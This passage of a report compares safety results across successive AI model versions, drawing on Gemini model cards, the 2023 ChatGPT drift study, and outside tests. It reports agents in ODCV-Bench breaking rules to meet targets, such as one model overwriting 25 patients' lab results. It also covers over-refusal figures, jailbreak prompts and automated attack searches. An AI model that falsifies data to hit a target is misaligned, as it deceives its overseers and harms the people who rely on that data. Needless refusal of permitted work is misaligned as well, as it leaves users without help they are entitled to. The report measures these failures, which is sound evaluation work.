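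With Flash-Lite, a user's settings can also determine which slice gets worse. The model did 2.5 points worse on text but 5.2 points better on images with thinking on than with thinking off. Testing only one mode would miss part of that difference.

Google also used what it called assurance evaluations. People outside the development team ran these tests and hid the prompts from the developers so that nobody could tune the model to them. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash performed similarly to Gemini 2.0 Flash on these tests, but gave no numbers, so it is unclear how large a difference would still have counted as similar. Google's technical report on the whole family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), went further and claimed that the models "maintain robust Safety metrics" compared with the 2.0 and 1.5 generations.

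### Gemini 3 and its successors

With Gemini 3, Google replaced the instruction-following line in its reports with one for unjustified refusals. The nine releases below run from Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, 2025) to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Lower is better in every column except tone.

| New model | Compared with | Text | Multilingual | Image | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
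| 3 Pro (November 2025) | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +7.9 | +3.7 |
| 3 Flash (December 2025) | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026) | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 | +14.59 | −14.41 |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
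| 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | 3.1 Flash-Lite | −8.14 | −0.92 | 0 | +3.04 | +5.32 |
| 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

Text safety improved while multilingual safety got worse in three of these releases (Gemini 3 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.8 Flash), though the multilingual change was tiny in the first two. Gemini 3 Pro is still the best example of a large gain hiding a loss, because its image violations rose by 3.1 points. Google DeepMind wrote that the model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro "across both safety and tone". That is true of the average, since the unweighted mean of the three safety violation measures fell by 2.4 points, but multilingual and image violations both rose.

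Google used almost the same words in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The mean improved by 0.04 points and two of the three lines again got slightly worse, so in this case the sensible reading is that nothing changed.

The multilingual result is easiest to follow over time in the Flash line. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports an improvement of 2.6 points, and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports another 5.45. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports a slight further improvement, along with a rise in text violations. Gemini 3.8 Flash then lost 5.4 points, nearly all of the gain from the previous two updates. The cards for 3.6 and 3.8 Flash came out six weeks apart, according to the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

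Google described the two largest changes differently. Google DeepMind wrote that the new model outperformed the old one on multilingual safety when multilingual violations fell by 5.45 points. When they rose by 5.4 points, it wrote that safety in other languages had "regressed slightly" and that the model performed similarly to its predecessor overall. Google did mention this regression in the text, which it hadn't done for the image result of Gemini 3 Pro.

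Adding up changes from several cards gives only a rough picture, because Google keeps revising its prompts and graders and warns in each card that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier ones. In 2025, image violations rose 12.9 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that they fell only 2.3 points with its successor. The next four Flash cards show no change. If the test had stayed the same, Gemini 3.8 Flash would still be more than ten points worse on images than Gemini 2.0 Flash. It is at least as likely that Google changed the test, or that a better grader stopped counting harmless answers as violations. Older models' scores under the current test and grader would settle the question, but the cards don't include them.

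Five releases in a row, including 3.5 Flash-Lite, had the same image violation rate as their predecessors, to the precision that Google reports. These zero changes are suspicious because even two equally safe models would usually differ by a prompt or two on a large test. The most likely reason is that the models now pass almost everything, as OpenAI's did on the standard set that it replaced with the Production Benchmarks. If so, a zero is weak evidence of how the models handle harder image prompts.

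### Refusals and tone

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite seems to have lowered its violation rate partly by refusing more. Its text violations fell by 8.14 points while its unjustified refusals rose by 5.32. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) acknowledges that the model was more likely to refuse on sensitive topics in order to stay safe. A year earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash had instead become more willing to answer and produced more violations.

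The trade-off between violations and unjustified refusals isn't inevitable. Gemini 3 Flash reduced text violations by 3.1 points and unjustified refusals by 10.4 points. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports that the model improved on its predecessor on all five measures.

Unjustified refusals have risen in every release since May 2026. Four updates to the Flash model added 0.8, 0.25, 0.84 and 1.1 points, about three points in total if the tests were comparable. Google called the level low each time and may well be right, but it doesn't publish the figure. This is the same kind of slow drift as the decline in OpenAI's scores for sexual content involving minors.

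The refusal results also make the September regression harder to explain. Google reports more unjustified refusals and fewer text violations for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the opposite of what one would expect if the model had become more permissive overall. The change seems to be specific to how the model handles languages other than English. That inference is weaker if Google ran the refusal test mostly in English, which it does not specify in the card.

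Tone is the least important measure for harm. It fell by 3.31 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Google DeepMind said this didn't affect the model's overall safety. The company had earlier described its 2.5 Flash models as sometimes "preachy", which is annoying but different from writing something dangerous.

### Google's account of false positives

Google mainly argues that most of the regressions are not real or not serious. It expects automated results to vary, so people review the flagged answers. In the 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google DeepMind reported that the regressions were overwhelmingly either false positives, where the grader had flagged an acceptable answer, or "not egregious". The second group came mostly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction.

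This makes the 12.9-point rise on images look much less alarming. But unlike a false positive, a mild violation still breaks Google's own policy, and Google doesn't give the proportion of each. If most of the losses were mild violations, the model did regress, in a way that Google considered tolerable.

False positives also need to change between versions before they can explain a regression. Let v be the true violation rate, f the share of answers that the grader wrongly flags, and m the share of violating answers that it misses, all as fractions of the whole test. The measured rate is

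$$r = v + f - m, \qquad \Delta r = \Delta v + \Delta f - \Delta m.$$

If the grader makes the same mistakes on both models, those mistakes don't affect the measured change. False alarms can explain the change only if the new model triggers more of them than the old one, perhaps because it now engages with borderline prompts and gives the grader more text to misclassify. To confirm this, reviewers would also have to check the old model's flagged answers. Some of those would turn out to be false alarms too, and removing them would make the new model look worse by comparison. Google doesn't say whether its reviewers checked the old model's answers.

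Reviewing flagged answers can't uncover violations that the grader missed. That matters most for the multilingual test, since a grader that is less accurate in some languages could pass harmful answers that no person would then see.

Google's later cards keep the sentence about false positives and mild violations but omit the description of the violations. The same sentence appears in the cards for 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.6 Flash, where no safety line got worse, and in the card for 3.8 Flash. It may be accurate each time, but because it doesn't change with the results, readers can't learn much from it about a particular 5.4-point rise.

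Human red teaming, in which specialists outside the development team try to provoke bad answers, offers a partial check. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash performed similarly to or better than 3.7 Flash on its content policies in this testing. It published no figures or breakdown by language, so this finding can't rule out the multilingual regression. The model also met the launch thresholds for child safety, which are a release gate, a rule that stops or escalates a release when a result crosses a limit. Google mentions no such limit for the multilingual result.

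Google listed "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" as one of the two main risks of Gemini 3 Pro, alongside jailbreaks. But none of its tables separates long conversations from single prompts, so readers can't track that risk from one version to the next.

### What the language results leave open

The multilingual result got worse in six of the eleven general releases in the two tables and improved in the other five. For Flash-Lite, which Google recommends for translation and other tasks, it got worse in 2025 and then improved twice. There is no sign of a steady decline in other languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the largest rise, more than three times the next largest.

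Google doesn't publish the number of prompts or any margin of error. If the test had 1,000 prompts, a violation rate of around 10% and independent samples for the two models, chance could plausibly move the difference by about 2.6 points either way. A rise of 5.4 points would then be hard to attribute to chance. With 200 prompts, the margin would be 5.9 points, and chance could explain the same rise. The changes of 0.1 or 0.2 points in late 2025 and early 2026 are too small to interpret with any realistic number of prompts.

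Google also doesn't name the languages, and the multilingual figure is an average across them. If the test weighted ten languages equally, a 5.4-point rise could mean 5.4 points in every language, or 27 points in two of them and none in the rest. The 0.48-point improvement in Gemini 3.7 Flash could likewise include a large loss in a single language. A company that serves customers only in Hindi or Swahili can't tell from the card whether results improved or worsened for its users.

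Stronger evidence would come from testing at least two versions of one model on the same prompts in several named languages. Testing a single version can show that it is less safe in one language than in another, but not whether the gap has grown since the previous version. Google's cards compare versions but pool the languages. OpenAI's tables for disallowed content, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6, have no rows for language, so they can't show changes by language.

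Google's results cannot show whether Anthropic's Claude models have regressed, because Anthropic uses different prompts, policies and graders. Finding a regression would require comparing successive Claude versions on the same test, within each policy area and each language. The relevant measures are the harmless-response rate (the share of forbidden requests that get a harmless answer) and the over-refusal rate (the share of acceptable requests that the model refuses).

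## The 2023 study of ChatGPT's changing behavior

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early comparison by researchers outside OpenAI. The study gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June than in March, while GPT-3.5 answered slightly more. The study became famous for a different result, a sharp drop in GPT-4's ability to recognize prime numbers, which turned out to depend heavily on which numbers were tested.

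### How the study worked

The researchers queried the snapshots through OpenAI's API. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1, a low setting that makes the answers less random. They used one main score for each task and also recorded reply length and mismatch, the share of prompts on which the two versions gave different final answers.

The first version of the paper covered four tasks, and the final version covers the eight below. Scores are percentages, listed for March and then June. A happy number eventually reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits.

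| Task | What the score counts | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | Correct answers | 84.0 → 51.1 | 49.6 → 76.2 |
| Counting happy numbers (500 questions) | Correct answers | 83.6 → 35.2 | 30.6 → 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers (lower is safer) | 21.0 → 5.0 | 2.0 → 8.0 |
| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Questions answered | 97.6 → 22.1 | 94.3 → 96.7 |
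| Questions that require several Wikipedia passages | Exact matches | 1.2 → 37.8 | 22.8 → 14.0 |
| Easy coding problems (50) | Code that passes as returned | 52.0 → 10.0 | 22.0 → 2.0 |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6 → 82.1 | about 54, little change |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact matches | 24.6 → 27.2 | 10.9 → 14.3 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on five of the eight tasks. GPT-4 solved more visual puzzles in June than in March, but it also had negative flips, failing some puzzles it had solved in March.

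### Sensitive questions

For the safety test, Chen and colleagues put together 100 questions that a model should decline to answer directly, such as a request to explain why women are inferior. They labeled every reply by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of the questions in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8.

The mismatch was 16% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3.5, equal to each model's net change. If a mismatch means that one version answered and the other didn't, GPT-4 stopped answering sixteen questions and started answering none, while GPT-3.5 started answering six and stopped answering none. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of such a one-sided result under McNemar's test would be about 0.00003 for GPT-4 and 0.03 for GPT-3.5.

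The GPT-3.5 update was probably a small safety regression on this slice, but the evidence is thin. When the researchers ran the June version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, 7.0% of its answers changed between runs. On this slice, six replies in a hundred changed between versions, which is no more than that run-to-run variation, although random changes would usually go in both directions.

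The replies also got shorter. GPT-4's average fell from 652 characters to 141, and GPT-3.5's from 354 to 298. GPT-4's replies shrank partly because it answered fewer questions and partly because its refusals changed. In March it typically explained what was wrong with the request, and in June it just apologized and said it couldn't help. The answer rate counts both kinds of refusal the same, though someone who sincerely believed the premise of a bigoted question would no longer get a rebuttal.

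The researchers then repeated the questions inside a popular jailbreak prompt that has the model play a fictional character. GPT-4 answered 78 of the 100 questions in March and 31 in June. GPT-3.5 answered all 100 in March and 96 in June.

GPT-3.5 therefore got worse on plain questions and slightly better on disguised ones. If the two sets were pooled, its answer rate would rise only from 51% to 52%, even though it answered four times as many plain questions as before. GPT-4 improved much more on disguised questions, but the study tested only one jailbreak. That prompt was the most upvoted in a large public collection, so OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to resist it specifically.

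### A test with only prime numbers

The first version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called the drop "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, asked the same question about 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, all four snapshots were equally bad at the task, and the updates had only changed the default guess.

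The algebra shows why a test with one right answer can't distinguish a changed guess from a lost ability. Suppose a share π of the test numbers are prime, and the model calls a share p of the primes and a share q of the composites "prime". Its accuracy is

$$A = \pi p + (1-\pi)(1-q).$$

With only primes in the test, π is 1 and the accuracy is just p, or how often the model says "prime" when the number is prime. A program that always printed "yes" would score 100%, and one that always printed "no" would score 0%, though neither can recognize a prime. With equal numbers of primes and composites, the formula becomes

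$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q),$$

and both programs score 50%. To do better, a model has to say "prime" more often for primes than for composites.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in their revision. The Harvard Data Science Review published the study in 2024 with the balanced results in the abstract. Price (2024), in *Journal Article*, reproduces that abstract. The scores for each class come from the study's breakdown of the answers.

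| GPT-4 | Primes correct | Composites correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The drop shrank from 95 points to 33. A test with only composites would have shown a 29-point improvement from the same update. The June version did hardly better than chance, as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued. But the March version got 70% of the composites right, which doesn't fit their claim that it almost always guessed "prime".

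The most likely explanation is that the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with factors below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67% of which end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would get every prime right and score about 84% overall, the same as GPT-4 in March.

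This doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on the last digit. The researchers read its reasoning for eight numbers and found it mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. But Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that GPT-4 often listed the possible factors and then wrote that none divided the number, without doing the divisions. The balanced test shows that GPT-4 got worse at this task with this prompt, but not that the March version could test whether a number is prime.

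The sensitive-question test has the same flaw, because refusing is always the right answer. The opinion survey consists of ordinary polling questions, so it is a rough check on whether the models had simply become less willing to answer anything. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the survey questions in March and 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 became slightly more willing to answer both the survey and the sensitive questions.

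Some of GPT-4's safety improvement could therefore come from a general tendency to decline questions. The survey can't confirm or rule this out, because OpenAI may have had separate reasons for stopping GPT-4 from offering opinions. Testing the model on harmless questions that resemble the sensitive ones would be a better check.

### Formatting errors

The coding test had another problem. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if it ran unedited and passed the tests. In June, GPT-4 began putting formatting marks around its code, which make it easier to read in a chat window but stop it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the score penalized the model for formatting meant to be helpful and did not measure whether the code itself was correct.

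The final paper also gives the scores after removing the extra text. GPT-4's score then rises from 52% in March to 70% in June, instead of falling to 10%, and GPT-3.5's rises from 46% to 48%. Chen and colleagues still consider the formatting a problem because they had asked for code only, and software that ran the replies directly would have broken. This is a fair complaint about following instructions, but GPT-4 had got better at writing the code.

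Their separate test of instruction following was just as strict. When asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalized "Yes." In the Wikipedia task, formatting made the older version look worse. GPT-4 scored 1.2% in March partly because the software couldn't parse its replies, even when they contained the right answer.

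An automatic safety grader that looks for particular refusal phrases could make the same kind of mistake if an update changed the wording of refusals. The researchers avoided this problem when measuring answer rates on sensitive questions by reading the replies themselves.

### Behavior and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor based their critique on the distinction between what a model can do (its capability) and what it does when given a particular prompt (its behavior). A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then shape its behavior through fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which they repeat regularly. So capabilities should stay about the same between updates, while behavior can change a lot.

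The math results mostly fit this account. The prompts asked the models to think step by step, and GPT-4 stopped doing so. Its average reply on the prime number test fell from 638 characters to 4, about the length of a bare yes or no. Chen and colleagues also tried prompts that didn't ask for reasoning:

| GPT-4 accuracy | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, with step-by-step instruction | 84.0% | 51.1% |
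| Primes, without it | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers, with step-by-step instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, without it | 27.0% | 32.0% |

Without the instruction to reason, GPT-4 dropped only 9 points on primes and improved on happy numbers. Most of the apparent decline came from how the model responded to that instruction.

In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) summarized their finding as "no evidence of capability degradation" and said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same abilities. This is weaker than showing that GPT-4 had lost no capabilities, which would have required finding a prompt that restored the March scores. Neither team reported such a prompt for the math tasks.

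The distinction is less reassuring for safety. If a new version gives someone dangerous advice, it doesn't help that a different prompt would have produced a refusal. A refusal also doesn't mean that the model has lost the ability to answer. The June version of GPT-4 answered only 5 of the sensitive questions when they were asked plainly but 31 when they were disguised, so it refused at least 26 questions in plain form that it answered in disguised form.

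### What two snapshots can establish

The study still shows that an update can change a deployed model a great deal in three months, and can change two models in opposite directions. Its critics agreed that behavior had changed. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' replies, which made the critique possible.

OpenAI gave some notice of the changes. In *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), it announced the new models on June 13, two weeks before it moved customers to them automatically, and let developers keep using the March versions. OpenAI described new features and better responsiveness to developers' instructions, but didn't mention that GPT-4 would decline more opinion questions or stop showing its reasoning. In *20th July 2023*, the programmer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker, but thought the lack of release notes might be the more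 important issue.

Two snapshots can't establish a trend, and these tasks weren't representative of how people used ChatGPT. The researchers chose them to show that large changes could happen on simple tasks. ChatLog, an earlier project that recorded ChatGPT's responses over time, had mostly found changes of less than 5% on common benchmarks.

The study can't establish why ChatGPT's behavior changed, because the researchers could see only its replies, not what OpenAI had changed. They offered two plausible explanations. Zou told Fortune (2023) that tuning a model to do better on some tasks can make it worse at others, and Chen and colleagues suggested that OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer.

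The study's tasks also did not compare performance across languages. Virtualization Review's *New OpenAI Functions Flop Amid 'More Stupid' Dev Complaints* (2023) quotes a developer who found the June version of GPT-3.5 significantly worse in French and other languages. This is only one person's complaint, but the study's tasks could not test it.

Later comparisons addressed some of these weaknesses. Xu and Wu compared three versions and repeated each question, and the study of Gemma models eventually counted only harmful answers rather than every direct answer.

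## Outside tests of successive versions in 2025 and 2026

Outside researchers compared many more models in 2025 and 2026 than the 2023 study of ChatGPT did. The two largest studies found that newer models were safer on average, but several studies found slices where safety got worse. The clearest regressions are in two recent models working as agents, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5. The evidence that GPT-5 handled self-harm worse than GPT-4o is much weaker.

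### Self-harm answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about self-harm and related subjects to GPT-4o and GPT-5. It counted 52 harmful answers (43%) from GPT-4o and 63 (53%) from GPT-5.

Eleven extra harmful answers sounds like a lot, but chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives

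$$z = \frac{0.525 - 0.433}{\sqrt{0.479 \times 0.521 \times \tfrac{2}{120}}} \approx 1.42,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16. If the two models were equally safe, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in six.

This calculation ignores the fact that both models got the same prompts. McNemar's test would take it into account, but the totals reveal only that the flips in the two directions differ by eleven. Several patterns fit:

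| Only GPT-5 harmful | Only GPT-4o harmful | p (exact McNemar test) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.04 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 36 | 25 | 0.20 |

The last row is roughly what one would expect if the two models failed independently on each prompt. In practice, hard prompts tend to be hard for both models, so the truth probably lies somewhere above that row. But the same totals are compatible with either a clear regression or none, and distinguishing the two requires the prompt-by-prompt results.

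OpenAI replied that the group had tested GPT-5 through the API, without ChatGPT's extra safeguards, and before an update in early October. Those safeguards may have reduced the harm that reached ChatGPT's users, but they don't explain why one model would do worse than the other if the group accessed both in the same way. The update is a weaker defense of the original release, which people had been using since August, than of the updated product. OpenAI's own tests do show a much better mental health score for GPT-5 Instant in October than in August.

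### Prompts with images

An update can also have opposite effects on prompts with and without images. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested four older models and their successors on the same 726 adversarial prompts. Half were text only, and the other half made the same requests with the help of an image. All were requests in US English for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior.

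People who didn't know which model wrote each response rated it from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), giving 82,256 ratings in total. The published attack success rates closely match the share of ratings above 1, so even a "mildly harmful" rating seems to count as a successful attack. The last column below gives rates under a stricter standard, calculated from the published ratings.

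| Versions | Attack success, with images | Attack success, text only | Ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

GPT's attack success rate rose 18 points with images and fell 4 points with text, so a text-only test would have shown a small improvement. Qwen's results moved in the opposite directions on a smaller scale, as it became much safer with images and slightly less safe with text.

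Refusals explain much of the GPT result. GPT-4o gave a stock refusal in 63% of the ratings, and GPT-5 did so in 0.4%. GPT-5 usually wrote something harmless instead, but raters considered its responses mildly harmful more often (13.9%, up from 4.0%). Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o was about twice as likely to refuse when a prompt came with an image, so ending outright refusals could reduce safety more on those prompts.

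Whether GPT-5 was less safe overall depends on how severe a harm must be to count. The share of responses with any harm rose, but the share rated moderately harmful or worse fell, and the share rated "extremely harmful" fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than its predecessor whether one counts any harm or only moderate harm and worse, though it still had the lowest rates of the four newer models.

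The study's ratings have a serious weakness. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, and the reported total of 29 participants implies that nobody rated both. A stricter second group would make every new model look worse. Raters also disagreed most often about whether a response was harmless or mildly harmful, which is the cutoff used to calculate the attack success rate.

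The contrast between images and text is more robust than either change alone, because the same group rated both kinds of response. For GPT, the image result worsened by 22 points relative to the text result:

$$(27 - 9) - (26 - 30) = 22 \text{ points}.$$

A generally stricter group of raters couldn't easily produce that difference, since strictness should raise both rates.

The paper also gives two figures for GPT-4o's attack success rate on text prompts, 4.3% in one passage and 30% in the full table. If the lower figure were right, GPT would have got much worse on text too. The 30% figure is more credible because it fits both the paper's comparison of the versions and its statistical model of the ratings. Ford and colleagues also compare models that differ in more than their release date. Pixtral Large, for instance, is bigger as well as newer than Pixtral 12B.

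### Agents under pressure to hit a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, which tests whether a model breaks the rules on its own initiative to complete an ordinary task, whereas a chatbot test measures what a model writes when someone asks for something harmful. The benchmark now also covers models from 2026.

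Each of its 40 scenarios gives the model a job, some rules, a set of files and the ability to run commands. In each one, the honest result falls short of a performance target. In one scenario, the model must recruit at least 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. MiniMax M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' lab results as probable data entry errors and overwrote them.

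Every scenario comes in two versions, which makes 80 runs per model. One version tells the model to make sure it reaches the target, and the other only mentions that reaching it would be desirable. Four AI judges score each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counts as a violation. Li and colleagues tested nine pairs of older and newer models this way. In the table, a positive change means more violations, and the intervals come from resampling the scenarios.

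| Versions | Violation rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen 3 30B → Qwen 3.6 27B | 39.2% → 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 (0905) → K2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
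| MiniMax M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen 3 Max → 3.6 Max Preview | 35.4% → 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 55.6% → 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

Violation rates fell in five families and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly distinguishable from chance. The average rate across all nine pairs hardly changed, going from 31.5% to 32.8%. The behavior of GLM, MiniMax and Gemini became less severe on average, although the changes in their violation rates could be due to chance.

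Testing nine pairs makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. After a rough correction based on the widths of the intervals, Grok's result remains significant (p of about 0.001), while GPT's falls just outside the usual threshold (p of about 0.055). The regression in Grok is therefore well supported. The regression in GPT, from 5 violations in the older model to 17 in the newer one, is probably real but needs another test.

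GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 were also on the panel of judges, which could bias the results. Li and colleagues left out each model's verdicts on its own runs. Including them would lower GPT-5.5's count from 17 to 14 and Grok 4.20's from 49 to 46, so neither increase depends on that choice. In 96.5% of cases, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether a run was a violation. However, no person checked the verdicts, and judges that make the same mistakes would still agree.

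The 40 scenarios can't represent all the work that agents do, and nearly half of them are about healthcare or drug trials. Small changes to a scenario also make a large difference. Models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant application with almost the same analysis. A different mix of scenarios could easily produce a different overall rate.

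GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 aren't consecutive versions either, so the test doesn't show which update raised the violation rate. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.1, which had done unusually well, but it still had the third-lowest rate of the twelve current models.

### Four generations of Gemma

Google's Gemma models have open weights, so researchers can keep running old versions. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* used an automated search to find attacks on each of four generations, from Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters) to Gemma 4 (31 billion). It ran the search three times per model with different random seeds. The attack success rate is the share of the search's retained attacks that got an answer a small Llama model judged harmful.

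| Category | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Harassment | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| All seven categories | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 overall, mostly because of cybercrime and misinformation, though it did better on copyright. In Gemma 4, the cybercrime problem was almost eliminated, but much of the misinformation problem remained.

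Gemma 4 was the safest generation overall, with an attack success rate a little over half of Gemma 1's, but its rate for misinformation was about seven times Gemma 1's. Anyone who upgraded from Gemma 1 to Gemma 4 because of the overall score would have got a model that was much easier to misuse for misinformation.

Three seeds are too few to establish this firmly. All three Gemma 3 runs had higher attack success rates than all three Gemma 2 runs, but six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Two of those splits separate the groups completely, one in each direction, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The paper's first version reported p-values of about 0.03, which its author withdrew after finding an error in the calculation.

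The category results vary even more. The three Gemma 2 runs gave 11%, 81% and 50% for cybercrime, and the standard deviation for misinformation in Gemma 4 is 31 points. The author had a larger Llama model check 46 verdicts of "harmful", and its verdict matched in only 34 cases, including six of nine for misinformation.

A simpler test in the same paper may be better evidence for the overall regression. The author also sent each model 400 plain harmful requests without searching for attacks, and the success rates were 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%. If all 400 requests counted, Gemma 3 gave about 45 harmful answers and Gemma 2 about 21, and an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.002. This result still relies on the same small judge and one run per model, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference.

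Attacks that the search found on other generations succeeded only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, compared with 33.7% for attacks made for it. A developer who reran Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen a large drop in the success rate and been misled into concluding that the new model was safer. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks carry a similar risk.

### Security flaws in generated code

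Code has an advantage over chat as a test of safety because researchers can run it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, an October 2026 study, tested 32 models from seven families by having them write 100 solutions to each of 119 programming tasks. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness, so no grader had to decide whether the result looked harmful.

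For each type of weakness, the study reports the share of working programs that turned out to be insecure. If p programs work and b of them are also secure, that share is

$$\text{vulnerability rate} = \frac{p - b}{p}.$$

Dividing by the working programs stops a model from looking safer just because its code fails.

On average, newer models wrote more secure code. Each family's newest flagship produced more programs that both worked and were secure than its first flagship. With one attempt per task, the share of OpenAI's programs that worked but were insecure fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's newest flagship wrote many more programs that were secure than its first, but also many more that worked, so the share that worked but were insecure stayed close to 30%.

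The results for individual weaknesses are less encouraging:

- **Reading outside allotted memory:** GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had no insecure programs of this type among those that worked. OpenAI's newest models did, and OpenAI was the only family to end up worse than it started.
- **Integer overflow**, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it: Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of any newest model, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none.
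- **Running untrusted input as code:** Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly eliminated this flaw, and Gemini 3.1 Pro brought it back.
- **Loading untrusted data unsafely:** DeepSeek's newest models were insecure in almost every working program.

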